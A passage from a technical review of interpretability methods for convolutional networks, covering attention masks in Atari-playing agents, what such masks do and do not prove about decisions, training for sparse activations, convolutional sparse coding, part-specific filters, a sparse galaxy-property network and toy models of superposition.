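Over 57 games, the program with attention had a median score of 407% of human level, compared with 285% for a deeper network with neither attention nor memory. The average scores were 1,649% and 1,480%. Results varied widely between games. In Chopper Command, the program with attention reached only 12%, while the deeper network reached 5,885%.

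Mott and colleagues also tested whether the dark parts of the masks matter. They set every weight below a tenth of the mask's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and let the trained program play on:

| Game | Score with weak weights removed, as a share of the normal score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |

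The program played about as well as before, so it relied mostly on cells with larger weights. With only 15 runs per setting, the test could easily miss a 10% drop in performance. It also doesn't show which of the bright cells mattered.

### Free-Lunch Saliency

In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) asked whether a program could have a readable mask without scoring lower. Like Yang's team, they placed an attention layer after the last convolutional layer of the standard network, but they used SoftPlus without normalisation. They tested each design on six games, trained it five times per game from different random seeds, and had each trained program play 8,192 times.

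The two main designs are called "Sparse" and "Dense", which is confusing because the names are unrelated to the share of zeros in the feature maps or the mask. Sparse uses the standard convolutional layers, with large strides and large receptive fields. Dense uses smaller strides and receptive fields, so its cells lie closer together and each covers less of the screen.

| Game | No attention | Yang's layer | Sparse | Sparse, normalised mask | Sparse, maps summed | Dense, maps summed |
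|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 583 | 6,634 | 6,584 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 605 | 624 | 598 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 3,851 | 5,094 | 4,524 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 3,943 | 5,421 | 3,409 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 1,670 | 2,440 | 1,161 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 2,562 | 9,359 | 11,206 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

Sparse scored higher on average than the network without attention in five of the six games. The scores vary widely, and in Space Invaders the spread of 13,230 is larger than the average. Nikulin and colleagues therefore claim only similar performance, which seems right. Dividing the mask by its sum lowered the average score in five games, most clearly in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. This is the most direct comparison here of masks with and without normalisation, and it favours unnormalised masks.

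Yang's layer did worse than no attention in five games, and in Beam Rider the score collapsed. Nikulin and colleagues trained all their programs with PPO, which Yang's team did not use, so the gains in the earlier paper may depend on the training method.

Nikulin and colleagues draw a mask by painting each cell's whole receptive field with a brightness proportional to the cell's weight. This shows the full area each cell can depend on, but it makes Sparse's masks very coarse. Dense's masks are much crisper. In Seaquest, Dense's mask brightens around the oxygen bar when the submarine is about to run out of air, just before it rises to refill.

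Dense scores lower than Sparse in every game, which Nikulin and colleagues present as a trade-off between sharp pictures and high scores. But Dense's maps are so large that the network fits in a graphics card's memory only if it sums each masked map over all positions, which discards information about where things are. When the researchers added the same step to Sparse, its scores fell too, and Dense then did better in four of the six games. Much of the drop in score therefore seems to come from the summing rather than the sharper mask, with Beam Rider as the main exception. Mott's network also sums over positions, but its position channels preserve some of the location information.

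### Comparison with human eye movements

Nikulin and colleagues also compared the masks with where people look. They used Atari-HEAD, a collection of 44 hours of human play recorded with an eye tracker, which includes five of their six games. One of their three measures, normalised scanpath saliency, first rescales the mask *s* to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then averages the rescaled mask *ŝ* over the pixels people looked at, where *f*(*i*, *j*) is the number of times someone's gaze rested on a pixel:

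$$\text{NSS} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} f(i,j)\,\hat{s}(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} f(i,j)}$$

A value of 0 means that these pixels are no brighter than average. The table includes DAQN, a version of an older attention network for Atari:

| Game | DAQN | Yang's layer | Sparse | Dense, maps summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.34 | 0.95 | 0.51 | **1.39** |
| Enduro | 0.59 | 0.92 | **1.59** | 0.63 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.88 | **0.94** | 0.63 | −0.14 |
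| Seaquest | 0.33 | **0.96** | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Space Invaders | **1.90** | 1.78 | 1.66 | −0.23 |

Each design comes first in at least one game, so none is clearly best. Nikulin and colleagues state that all the models did better than random, but Dense scored below 0 in two games. On another measure, which corrects for people's habit of looking at certain parts of the screen, Sparse scored 0.453 in Seaquest, below the chance level of 0.5.

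A high score would not prove that a mask is accurate. People notice things at the edge of their vision without looking at them, and a program can win by using parts of the screen that people ignore. Some evidence suggests that human gaze is at least a rough guide. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Guo and colleagues in which the heat maps of Atari programs became more like human gaze during training, and this went along with better play. This correlation across training is little evidence that any particular mask is right.

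### Masks that are diffuse themselves

Training an attention layer to help win games does not require its mask to stay concentrated. Mott and colleagues found that some of their masks had sharp peaks while others were spread widely. A widely spread mask brings back the problem of dense non-zero values that the attention layer was meant to solve, especially when each cell of the mask covers a large part of the screen.

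At the 2019 AI Safety Camp, a programme of short research projects, Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues tried to fix this by penalising spread. They measured it with the entropy of the mask, where *m*<sub>1</sub> to *m*<sub>n</sub> are the weights and add up to 1:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \ln m_i$$

As with the entropy over channels earlier, *e<sup>H</sup>* is roughly the number of cells that share the weight. For a mask of 7 by 7 cells:

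| How the weight is distributed | Entropy *H* | Effective number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| All in one cell | 0 | 1 |
| Equally over three cells | 1.10 | 3 |
| Half in one cell, half spread over the other 48 | 2.63 | 13.9 |
| Equally over all 49 cells | 3.89 | 49 |

Half of the third mask's weight lies in cells that would appear almost black on a screen. The mask would still look sharp, because its peak is 48 times as bright as any other cell. Mott's test, which removed the weak weights, would have revealed such a mask, so it is reassuring that the program's scores held up.

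The Safety Camp team rebuilt Yang's program, trained it with PPO on six games, and added λ*H* to the loss, which training minimises. A larger λ pushes the mask to concentrate more. If λ is too large, the program may no longer be able to combine information from distant parts of the screen. According to the report, a λ of 0.0005 did not slow training in the environments tested, and the masks could become noticeably more concentrated without a loss of points.

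Beam Rider was the exception, since none of the programs learned to play it well, with or without the penalty. The team ended training after 10 million frames, which they note is about when PPO starts to make progress in this game. The Free-Lunch Saliency results suggest that Yang's layer may also be a cause, since programs with the layer averaged only 583 points in Beam Rider after 50 million steps, against 6,949 without it. The Beam Rider results therefore cannot be used to judge whether the penalty is harmless.

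Concentrated masks also made it possible to draw a tree of the features behind a peak. For each peak in a mask, the team found the activations in the layer below that contributed most to it, then repeated this for each of those activations, layer by layer, down to the screen. The tree shows which small features combine into larger ones and where each is located. It could show whether the network combined the ball and the paddle in Breakout, whereas a flat heat map can only mark them both. But the tree leaves out weaker contributions, much as thresholded feature maps leave out weaker activations.

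This evidence is fairly weak. The report is a self-published web page that has not been peer-reviewed, and it covers one training method and short training runs. It shows that the penalty can make masks more concentrated with little loss of points. The project did not test whether the concentrated masks describe the program's decisions better.

*SSINet*'s training goal also favours small masks, but in a different way. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the goal is a mask that keeps as little of the screen as possible while changing the program's behaviour as little as possible.

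### Giving each cell its own pixels

Concentrating the weight does not help much if a single cell can depend on a fifth of the screen. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, attack this problem with a design they call the Interpretable Feature Extractor. The convolutional layers before the mask use filters whose stride equals their width, so that neighbouring filter positions never overlap. In the formula for receptive fields given earlier, setting *S<sub>n</sub>* = *F<sub>n</sub>* gives

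$$r_n = r_{n-1} + (F_n - 1)\,d_{n-1} = F_n\,d_{n-1} = d_n \quad \text{if } r_{n-1} = d_{n-1}$$

Since *r*<sub>0</sub> = *d*<sub>0</sub> = 1, the receptive field at every layer is exactly as wide as the distance between cells. Each cell therefore depends only on its own block of pixels, so stretching the mask over the screen puts every weight in the right place. A softmax mask multiplies these features, and ordinary overlapping layers then process the result, because using only non-overlapping filters makes learning less efficient.

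Pham and Cangelosi trained the design on 57 Atari games for 50 million frames each. The table gives average and median scores as percentages of human level. (The paper's own table seems to have the two labels swapped for these rows.)

| Design | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | 922% | 140% |
| Attention with overlapping filters | 955% | 146% |
| Non-overlapping filters only | 896% | 134% |
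| Interpretable Feature Extractor | 944% | 157% |

The full design therefore lowers game scores little or not at all. Pham and Cangelosi report that its masks were clear and accurate in all 57 games, while masks from overlapping filters were blurred or shifted away from the objects. The mathematics supports the claim about location, but the claim about clarity rests on the researchers' own inspection, with no user study or numerical measure. Not every training run produced clear masks. In some games, the program got stuck doing nothing, which left the screen unchanged and the mask blurred, and the researchers had to train several times on games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge.

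Each input also contains four consecutive screens, so a moving ball appears in up to four places, and the mask shows a trail. The design separates positions on the screen, but it doesn't separate the four screens from each other.

*TaskSense* avoids overlap more directly by applying its mask to the image before any convolution. It assigns one weight to each block of neighbouring pixels, so the mask is coarse, but each weight corresponds to a known area.

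### What a mask proves about a decision

If an attention weight is exactly zero, the activations at that position are multiplied by zero, so changing them while holding the mask fixed cannot change the decision, as long as no other path bypasses the attention layer. An ordinary heat map does not guarantee this. In practice the weights are only close to zero, so the guarantee is approximate, and large activations can partly offset small weights.

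The guarantee also applies to activations rather than pixels. In the standard Atari network, 25 cells cover a pixel in the middle of the screen, and the pixel's information is lost only if all of them have a weight of zero. A mask with weight only in the central cell appears to select 2% of the screen when stretched over it, but it can pass on information from 18%. The self-driving paper's claim that masked areas did not affect the output is therefore too strong for networks with overlapping filters. It could hold for pixels outside the receptive fields of all unmasked cells, but even those pixels may have influenced the mask.

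Information can also spread through memory. The convolutional part of Mott's network carries values from one step to the next, and its 3 by 3 filters can move them one cell further at each step. After enough steps, a cell may contain information that started on the other side of the screen. The network that chooses the move also retains earlier answers, so a move can depend on something that was bright several screens ago and is dark now.

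A masked area can influence the decision even in a network without overlap or memory, because the network has to process the area to decide that its weight should be low. Suppose a program gives a high weight to any corridor with a ghost in it. A dark corridor then means there is no ghost, and the program may enter it for that reason. If we pasted a ghost into the corridor, the mask and the move would both change. The dark mask therefore doesn't show that the program's choice was independent of the corridor.

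A large mask weight is less informative about a cell's influence than a small one. Like a bright activation, a cell with a large mask weight can have little effect on the score if later layers multiply its activations by small weights. The mask is also the same for every possible move, so it cannot show whether a bright region counted for or against the move the program chose.

Masks can also fail in situations that did not occur in training. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) compares three kinds of attention network in a game in which the player has to dodge balls and enemies. On a training level, the network with a mask on its inputs gave most weight to the player's surroundings and some parts of the walls. On a new level, it still gave weight to the player's surroundings, but also to areas with no apparent meaning, which the paper treats as a failure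 of the mask to generalise. The mask still accurately showed the weights the network applied, even though they were badly chosen. This makes it useful for finding faults, but only if the viewer does not assume that a bright region must be important.

Researchers have to compare the mask with behaviour to find out whether a bright region matters. Beylier and colleagues make the same point about heat maps of game-playing programs, and they combine their measurements with tests of how the programs play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) compares masks with behaviour in a game where two separately trained programs collect apples together. When several apples were equally good, the masks of programs trained with the method MATE converged on the same apple. The masks of programs trained with another method highlighted different regions, and those programs failed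 to settle on a common target. This match between masks and behaviour makes the masks more believable, but it doesn't establish that the difference in masks caused the difference in behaviour.

Mott and colleagues also pasted a picture of a fish into Seaquest at a time and place where none ever appeared in training. The mask brightened at the fish, and the submarine moved towards it and fired. Because the fish was only a picture, the shot did not remove it, and the submarine turned back and fired again. The fish caused the program's actions, but it lay in the receptive fields of several cells, so the experiment does not show that the information reached the program through the brightest one. Setting that cell's weight to zero and checking whether the submarine still fired would have tested this directly.

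## Training layers to leave most positions at zero

Heat maps and attention masks add a picture that is easier to read, but they leave the non-zero values in the feature maps. Researchers can also change how a network trains so that the maps themselves are mostly zero, usually to save computation. In *Inducing and Exploiting Activation Sparsity for Fast Inference on Deep Neural Networks*, Kurtz, Kopinsky and colleagues (2020) increase the share of zeros to make networks run faster. Researchers with this aim report speed and accuracy, so the effects of sparse maps on these are much better documented than the maps' readability.

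### Penalising activations

Georgiadis (2018), in *Accelerating Convolutional Neural Networks via Activation Map Compression*, adds the absolute values of the activations to the loss, the measure of error that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error} + \sum_l \alpha_l \sum_{c,i,j} |a_{l,c}(i,j)|$$

Here *a<sub>l,c</sub>*(*i*, *j*) is an activation in channel *c* of layer *l* after ReLU, and α<sub>l</sub> sets the strength of the penalty for that layer. The derivative of |*a*| is 1 for every positive *a*, so the penalty pushes an activation of 0.01 toward zero as strongly as one of 10. A penalty on squares would have a derivative of 2*a*, which shrinks with the activation, so it would leave many small non-zero values.

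Georgiadis took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further with the penalty. Each cell gives the share of non-zero activations, then the accuracy:

| Network | Original | Sparse version | Sparser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60.6%, 69.64% | 49.5%, 69.85% | 34.3%, 68.62% |
| ResNet-34 | 57.4%, 73.26% | 46.9%, 73.95% | 29.6%, 67.73% |
| Inception-V3 | 53.8%, 75.76% | 33.7%, 76.14% | 25.3%, 68.94% |

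The first reduction lowers accuracy in none of the three networks, and the small gains may come partly from the extra training. Reducing further lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point in ResNet-18, but by 5.5 and 6.8 points in the other two. Even the sparser versions are far from readable, because at 34% non-zero, a layer with 512 channels still has about 175 active channels per position on average.

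The penalty lowers the total without favouring any of the three directions of density described earlier. It may make every map slightly sparser, or empty some channels and leave others full. It also depends on scale, so shrinking a channel's values and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate lowers the penalty without producing any new zeros. The usual penalty on large weights, which Georgiadis keeps, discourages this rescaling.

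The Hoyer index does not change with scale, so a penalty based on it cannot be lowered by shrinking all the activations equally. *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (2026) compared a Hoyer penalty with the absolute-value penalty. At one penalty strength, the Hoyer version had less activity and a smaller error. The networks estimate physical quantities from sensor data and communicate in pulses, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers.

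### Keeping only the largest values

A top-k layer imposes zeros directly. It keeps the *k* largest values in some group and sets the rest to zero. The choice of group determines which kind of density falls, as a block of three channels with four positions each shows:

| | Before | Largest value in each map | Largest value at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 7, 6 |
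| Channel 2 | 1, 2, 5, 1 | 0, 0, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Channel 3 | 0, 3, 1, 2 | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Choosing which values to keep within each map leaves few non-zero positions, so every tile is nearly blank. Choosing at each position leaves fewer non-zero channels, but here it also leaves one map completely full. In *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* (2019), all filters compete at each position. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) chooses within each channel, and its code keeps 10% of the positions by default, or 19 of the 196 cells in a 14 by 14 map.

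Even if each channel's map is sparse, few positions may be zero in every channel. If each of 512 maps kept only one of its 196 values, with the positions chosen independently and uniformly at random, only about 7% of positions would be zero in every map. In practice, the kept values probably cluster on objects, which would leave more positions at zero. But a rule that treats each channel separately can't guarantee that a position is zero in all of them, as an attention weight of zero does.

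Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, measured how much the discarded values matter. They added a layer to ResNet-18 that keeps the top 20% of positions in each channel, and trained the network on two sets of ten ImageNet classes. They also tested it on photographs whose textures another program had replaced, leaving the shapes. In another version, they replaced every kept value in a channel with the average of that channel's kept values, so that each map recorded only which positions were kept and one overall strength.

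| Accuracy | Set 1 | Set 1, restyled | Set 2 | Set 2, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 87.8% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 52.4% |
| Top 20% of positions | 89.4% | 55.4% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| Top 20%, values averaged | 84.9% | 56.8% | 75.5% | 53.1% |

Discarding 80% of the positions did no harm here and helped when texture was misleading. The averaged version lost 3 to 6 points on normal photographs, so the winning positions carry most, but not all, of the information the network needs. This is encouraging for anyone who reads maps by where they are bright. But the test used only one sparse layer and ten-class tasks, and the full 1,000 classes could be harder to tell apart without the discarded values.

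The values that top-k sets to zero carry information about texture. Li and colleagues generated images to match the activations of an ordinary VGG16, with and without the strongest responses. The images made without them lost most of their structure and kept mainly texture. A top-k map may therefore leave out the texture a network uses to recognise fur or fabric. In a network trained to generate images, the positions that top-k kept gradually joined up into connected object parts, although the rule doesn't require them to be neighbours. The size of the parts depended on *k*, so the choice of *k* affects what the pictures appear to show.

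### One winner per map

In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) keep only the largest activation in each feature map when training an autoencoder, and set the rest to zero. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate code. In this one, convolutional layers turn an image into feature maps, and one more layer of filters rebuilds the image from the maps. Without the constraint, the filters learn nothing useful, because each map can copy the pixels. With 128 maps of 28 by 28 cells, the autoencoder has to rebuild a handwritten digit from 128 non-zero activations, one in 784 of the entries.

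This rule still forces every channel to contribute to every image. A lifetime rule removes that requirement by comparing each channel's winners across a batch of images and keeping only the strongest. In a batch of 100, a 5% rule keeps five winners per channel and sets the other 95 to zero, which leaves an average of about six active entries per image.

After training, however, Makhzani and Frey switch off both winner-take-all rules because they found that a softer constraint improved classification. The rules still shape what the filters respond to, but the classifier receives ordinary ReLU maps, shrunk by max pooling, which can be much denser than the maps in training. A classifier using these maps misclassified 0.48% of MNIST digits and reached 80.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

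### Convolutional sparse coding

An ordinary convolutional layer computes each activation without regard to the others. Convolutional sparse coding instead looks for a small set of activations that together account for the layer's input. Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, build this search into a layer that can replace any convolutional layer. Its weights form a dictionary, a learned set of small patterns. Given an input **x**, the layer outputs the feature maps **z** that minimise

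$$\frac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathcal{A}(\mathbf{z})\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{c,i,j} |z_c(i,j)|$$

The layer computes the rebuilt input 𝒜(**z**) by placing a copy of each pattern *c* at every position (*i*, *j*), multiplying each copy by *z<sub>c</sub>*(*i*, *j*) and adding them up. The first term is half the sum of the squared errors in the rebuilt input, and the second is the absolute-value penalty again. A larger λ gives more zeros and a less accurate rebuilt input.

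The exact zeros come from a step called shrinkage, which moves a number η towards zero by a fixed amount θ and stops there:

$$T_\theta(\eta) = \text{sgn}(\eta)\,\max(|\eta| - \theta,\; 0)$$

If the patterns don't overlap and each has length 1, a single shrinkage with θ = λ solves the whole problem. Here η is how well a pattern matches the input at some position, and λ is 0.5:

| Match η | After ReLU | After shrinkage |
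|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | −1.5 |

ReLU keeps the faint positive match and removes the strong negative one, whereas shrinkage removes faint matches of either sign. In the second row, zero is a better entry than 0.4. An entry of 0.4 would reproduce the input perfectly but add a penalty of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, while an entry of 0 has no penalty and leaves an error term of only ½ × 0.4² = 0.08.

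Copies of patterns at neighbouring positions overlap, so a larger entry for one can reduce the entry needed for another. Suppose the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the input is (3, 0), three times the first pattern. An ordinary layer with these patterns as filters outputs 3 and 2.4, because the second pattern resembles the first. The best sparse code is 2.5 and 0, because the first pattern accounts for most of the input and too little remains to justify a non-zero entry for the second.

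The layer finds this answer in rounds. Each round rebuilds the input from the current code, compares what is still missing with every pattern, adds a fraction *t* of the result to the code, and shrinks:

$$\mathbf{z} \leftarrow T_{\lambda t}\big(\mathbf{z} + t\,\mathcal{A}^{*}(\mathbf{x} - \mathcal{A}(\mathbf{z}))\big)$$

𝒜* is the operation that compares the missing part with the patterns. With *t* = 0.5, the code in the example starts at zero and becomes 1.25 and 0.95 after one round, then 1.50 and 0.93 after two. The second entry reaches exactly zero only in round 17. Dai and colleagues use FISTA, a faster variant whose first two rounds are the same, and they normally stop after two. Their layers therefore only approximate the sparsest good code, and some entries that would reach zero with more rounds are still nonzero.

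In the main experiments, they replaced only the first convolutional layer of each network. They also trained versions with every convolutional layer replaced. On ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy | Training speed (images per second) | Memory in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.98% | 2,100 | 24.1 GB |
| ResNet-18, first layer replaced | 69.47% | 1,800 | 37.6 GB |
| ResNet-18, all replaced | 69.37% | 490 | 121.9 GB |
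| ResNet-34 | 72.83% | 1,400 | 32.3 GB |
| ResNet-34, first layer replaced | 72.67% | 1,200 | 46.4 GB |
| ResNet-34, all replaced | 72.54% | 300 | 157.7 GB |

Accuracy hardly changes, but replacing every layer makes training more than four times slower and uses about five times the memory. In a ResNet-18 with its first layer replaced, running eight rounds instead of two raised accuracy from 69.47% to 69.79%.

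The maps are also less sparse than the method's name suggests. Across 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 52% of the new layer's outputs were zero. Dai and colleagues call this highly sparse and contrast it with the dense output of ordinary convolutional layers. That contrast holds before ReLU, but after ReLU about half the entries in AlexNet's first layer were also zero, without any sparse coding.

The benefit is clearer on noisy images. On CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, an ordinary ResNet-18 was right 44.4% of the time and the sparse-coding version 50.6%. Raising λ after training sets more of the faint matches to zero, many of which are noise. Adjusting λ to the noise raised the sparse-coding version's accuracy to 64.9%.

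### Rebuilding the input from the map

Because the dictionary describes how to get from the maps back to the input, the layer needs no extra tool for drawing what its maps contain. In the example above, the code 2.5 and 0 gives 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.5, 0), slightly weaker than the true input of (3, 0). If all the convolutional layers are of this kind, the same step can be repeated down to the pixels:

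$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} \approx \mathcal{A}_1(\mathcal{A}_2(\cdots \mathcal{A}_l(\mathbf{z}_l)))$$

Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet also runs backwards through a network, but it starts from one chosen activation and reuses filters that were not trained for reconstruction. The sparse coding formula uses all the maps of a layer at once. It is approximate because it omits the normalisation and other steps that the network keeps between these layers.

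Dai and colleagues show such pictures for five photographs. The pictures from early layers are detailed, while those from deep layers are blurred outlines, which suggests that the network gradually drops unneeded details. The researchers call their evidence on interpretability preliminary and leave further study for later. They don't report testing whether the pictures help anyone understand a decision.

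A more basic limitation is that the layer's objective rewards it for rebuilding the whole input, including background that has no bearing on the answer. A patch of grass needs active entries just as a dog does, and a zero means only that the layer used no pattern at that position. Training for accuracy also shapes the dictionary, but nothing in the objective ties the zeros to what the later layers don't use. Sparse coding therefore gives a shorter description of the image but doesn't show which parts of it the network uses.

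### One filter, one object part

To make filters easier to interpret, *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) uses a penalty that pushes each filter in the top layers to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as the head of a cat, and to stay inactive for everything else. The method doesn't need labels for the parts. It assigns each filter to the class whose images activate it most, and the filter learns during training which part to detect.

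For an *n* by *n* map, the method has *n*² templates, one for each cell where the part might be. The template for cell μ is highest at μ and falls with the distance *d*, counted in horizontal plus vertical steps:

$$t(d) = \tau\,\max\left(1 - \frac{4d}{n},\; -1\right)$$

τ is a small constant. One more template is −τ everywhere and stands for "the part is absent". In a 14 by 14 map, the values in units of τ are:

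| Distance from the peak | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template value | 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.71 | −1 |

When the network processes an image, it finds the strongest cell in each map, multiplies the map by the template centred on that cell, and sets negative results to zero. Every cell more than three steps from the strongest one becomes zero, so at most 25 of the 196 cells can stay non-zero.

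The templates also define the filter loss, which training lowers along with the classification error. For a filter's maps *m* and the templates *T*, with *P* for probability, the loss is

$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{m,\,T} P(m,T)\,\ln\frac{P(m,T)}{P(m)\,P(T)}, \qquad P(m\mid T) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i,j} m(i,j)\,t(i,j)\Big)$$

The first sum is the mutual information between maps and templates, which is high when each map clearly fits one template and no other. Zhang and colleagues show that lowering the loss reduces uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's class and about where in the image the part is. The loss therefore encourages sparsity across images as well as across positions.

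They tested the method on networks that each recognise one of six kinds of animal. The part score is the share of images in which the filter's strongest activations overlap sufficiently with the same labelled part. The location spread measures how much the distance between a filter's peak and landmarks such as the head varies, as a fraction of the image diagonal. Each cell gives the ordinary network first and the one with the filter loss second:

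| Network | Part score | Location spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.40% → 93.93% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.82% → 94.17% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.74% → 95.47% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.66% → 95.39% |

The part scores improve a lot, but the researchers computed them after the masking step, which makes every map compact regardless of what the filter has learned. The location spread is more convincing because masking doesn't move the peak. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.3 points in these single-animal networks, but rose from 89.71% to 91.60% when one VGG-16 had to distinguish all six animals.

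*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) extends the same approach. The method suits objects with distinct parts better than textures, because the loss discourages a filter from responding in several places. Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks because their shortcuts mix the patterns of different filters in one map, so the results do not cover one of the most common designs.

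### Four features per galaxy

*Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (Wu, 2025) describes a more recent network that is sparse by design. It is a ResNet-18 modified to average each of its last 512 feature maps over all positions and keep only the four largest averages. The prediction is a weighted sum of those four numbers. One version uses a photograph of a galaxy to estimate its metallicity, here the oxygen content of its gas. Using only its two most frequently active features, it had a typical error of 0.087 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.2. An ordinary convolutional network had achieved 0.085.

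Explaining a prediction now means looking at no more than four maps. Because the last step is a weighted sum of averages, the formula for class activation mapping also applies, and it gives the exact contribution of every position in those maps. The maps can still be dense, since the rule selects channels, not positions. Wu suggests using smaller receptive fields to tie features to fewer pixels.

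The two main metallicity features are also dense across images, with one active for 99.6% of galaxies and the other for 87.9%. An astronomer therefore learns little from whether they are active and has to look at how strongly. Wu describes the first as "red, face-on, bright core" and the second as blue, edge-on discs. The second partly reflects how the measurements were made, because the telescope's fibres collect light from a disc's metal-poor outskirts when it is edge-on but miss that light when it is face-on. The feature is useful for predicting the recorded metallicity, but it would be wrong to treat it as a fact about edge-on galaxies.

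### Sparse channels without a name

People may still be unable to describe what a sparse map represents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the part a filter detects has no explicit name, unlike a labelled head or tail. A filter could consistently mark a patch between neck and shoulder and score well on location even if viewers have no word for that patch. Wu's first metallicity feature responds strongly to both red elliptical galaxies and some face-on discs, and it took an expert to see what they might have in common.

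More zeros don't necessarily help with this. When Makhzani and Frey trained on handwritten digits with a lifetime rule of 20%, the filters learned useful strokes. At 5%, the features became so rare and varied that they no longer split the digits into sensible parts. Researchers who fit sparse autoencoders to trained networks also treat the two properties separately. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) scores a unit by how similar its most strongly activating images are, regardless of how sparse the unit is.

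A network can also spread one concept over several sparse channels. The absolute-value penalty doesn't prevent this, because it penalises one channel at 2 as much as two channels at 1. A top-k rule doesn't prevent it either. Four channels can be chosen from 512 in about 2.8 billion ways, so a network could in principle represent concepts by combinations of channels that have no meaning individually. Wu hoped that the limit of four would force each concept into as few channels as possible. But in the version that predicts a galaxy's spectral lines, the eight most frequent features were still significantly correlated. This could be because some of them shared a concept, or because the properties of galaxies are themselves related.

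Missing feature names matter less for the prediction itself, because the weighted sum in Wu's network gives each feature's exact contribution to the estimate, even if nobody can describe the feature.

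## Rewriting dense activations as a few active features

Training layers to be sparse does not stop a network from spreading one concept over several channels. Some researchers therefore leave the network as it is and change how they read its activations. They think the problem comes from reading one channel at a time, so they treat the activations of all channels at one position as one activation vector and look for a few meaningful patterns that add up to it. The vector can be dense even if only two or three patterns are present. Once they know the patterns, they can map each one's strength across positions, and most values in each map should be zero.

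Bau found that channels are easier to interpret than random mixtures of them, but well-chosen combinations could be easier still.

### Three features in two channels

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which means a fixed ratio between the channels. If feature *k* has direction **d**<sub>k</sub> and strength *s<sub>k</sub>*, the activation vector is

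$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_k s_k\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has channels. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so one active feature can look like weak activity in others. This effect is called interference.

Three features fit into two channels if their directions point to the corners of a triangle: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. To read a feature's strength, we multiply the activation vector by the feature's direction, entry by entry, add up the products and apply ReLU:

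| Features present | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top three rows, five of the six channel values are non-zero, but only three of the nine readings are. Maps of the two channels would be dense and have no obvious meaning, while the three features are sparse and easy to tell apart. The scheme works only if features rarely occur together. When A and B are both present, their readings fall to half their true strength, and when all three features are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

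Elhage and colleagues tested when networks learn such arrangements. They generated artificial features and trained small networks to compress them into fewer channels and then recover them. When the features were always active, the networks stored only the most important ones, each in its own channel. The networks stored more features than they had channels when the features were rarely active, for example five in two channels, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without a ReLU at the output never did this, because they had nothing to remove the negative interference.

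This shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues consider it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Later theory, such as *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026), studies almost the same small model. The channels in that model can also be negative, as in the table. Channels can't be negative after a ReLU, so a layer that ends in one would need a different arrangement, such as the overlapping code for dogs and flowers described earlier.

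### Grouping channels by matrix factorisation

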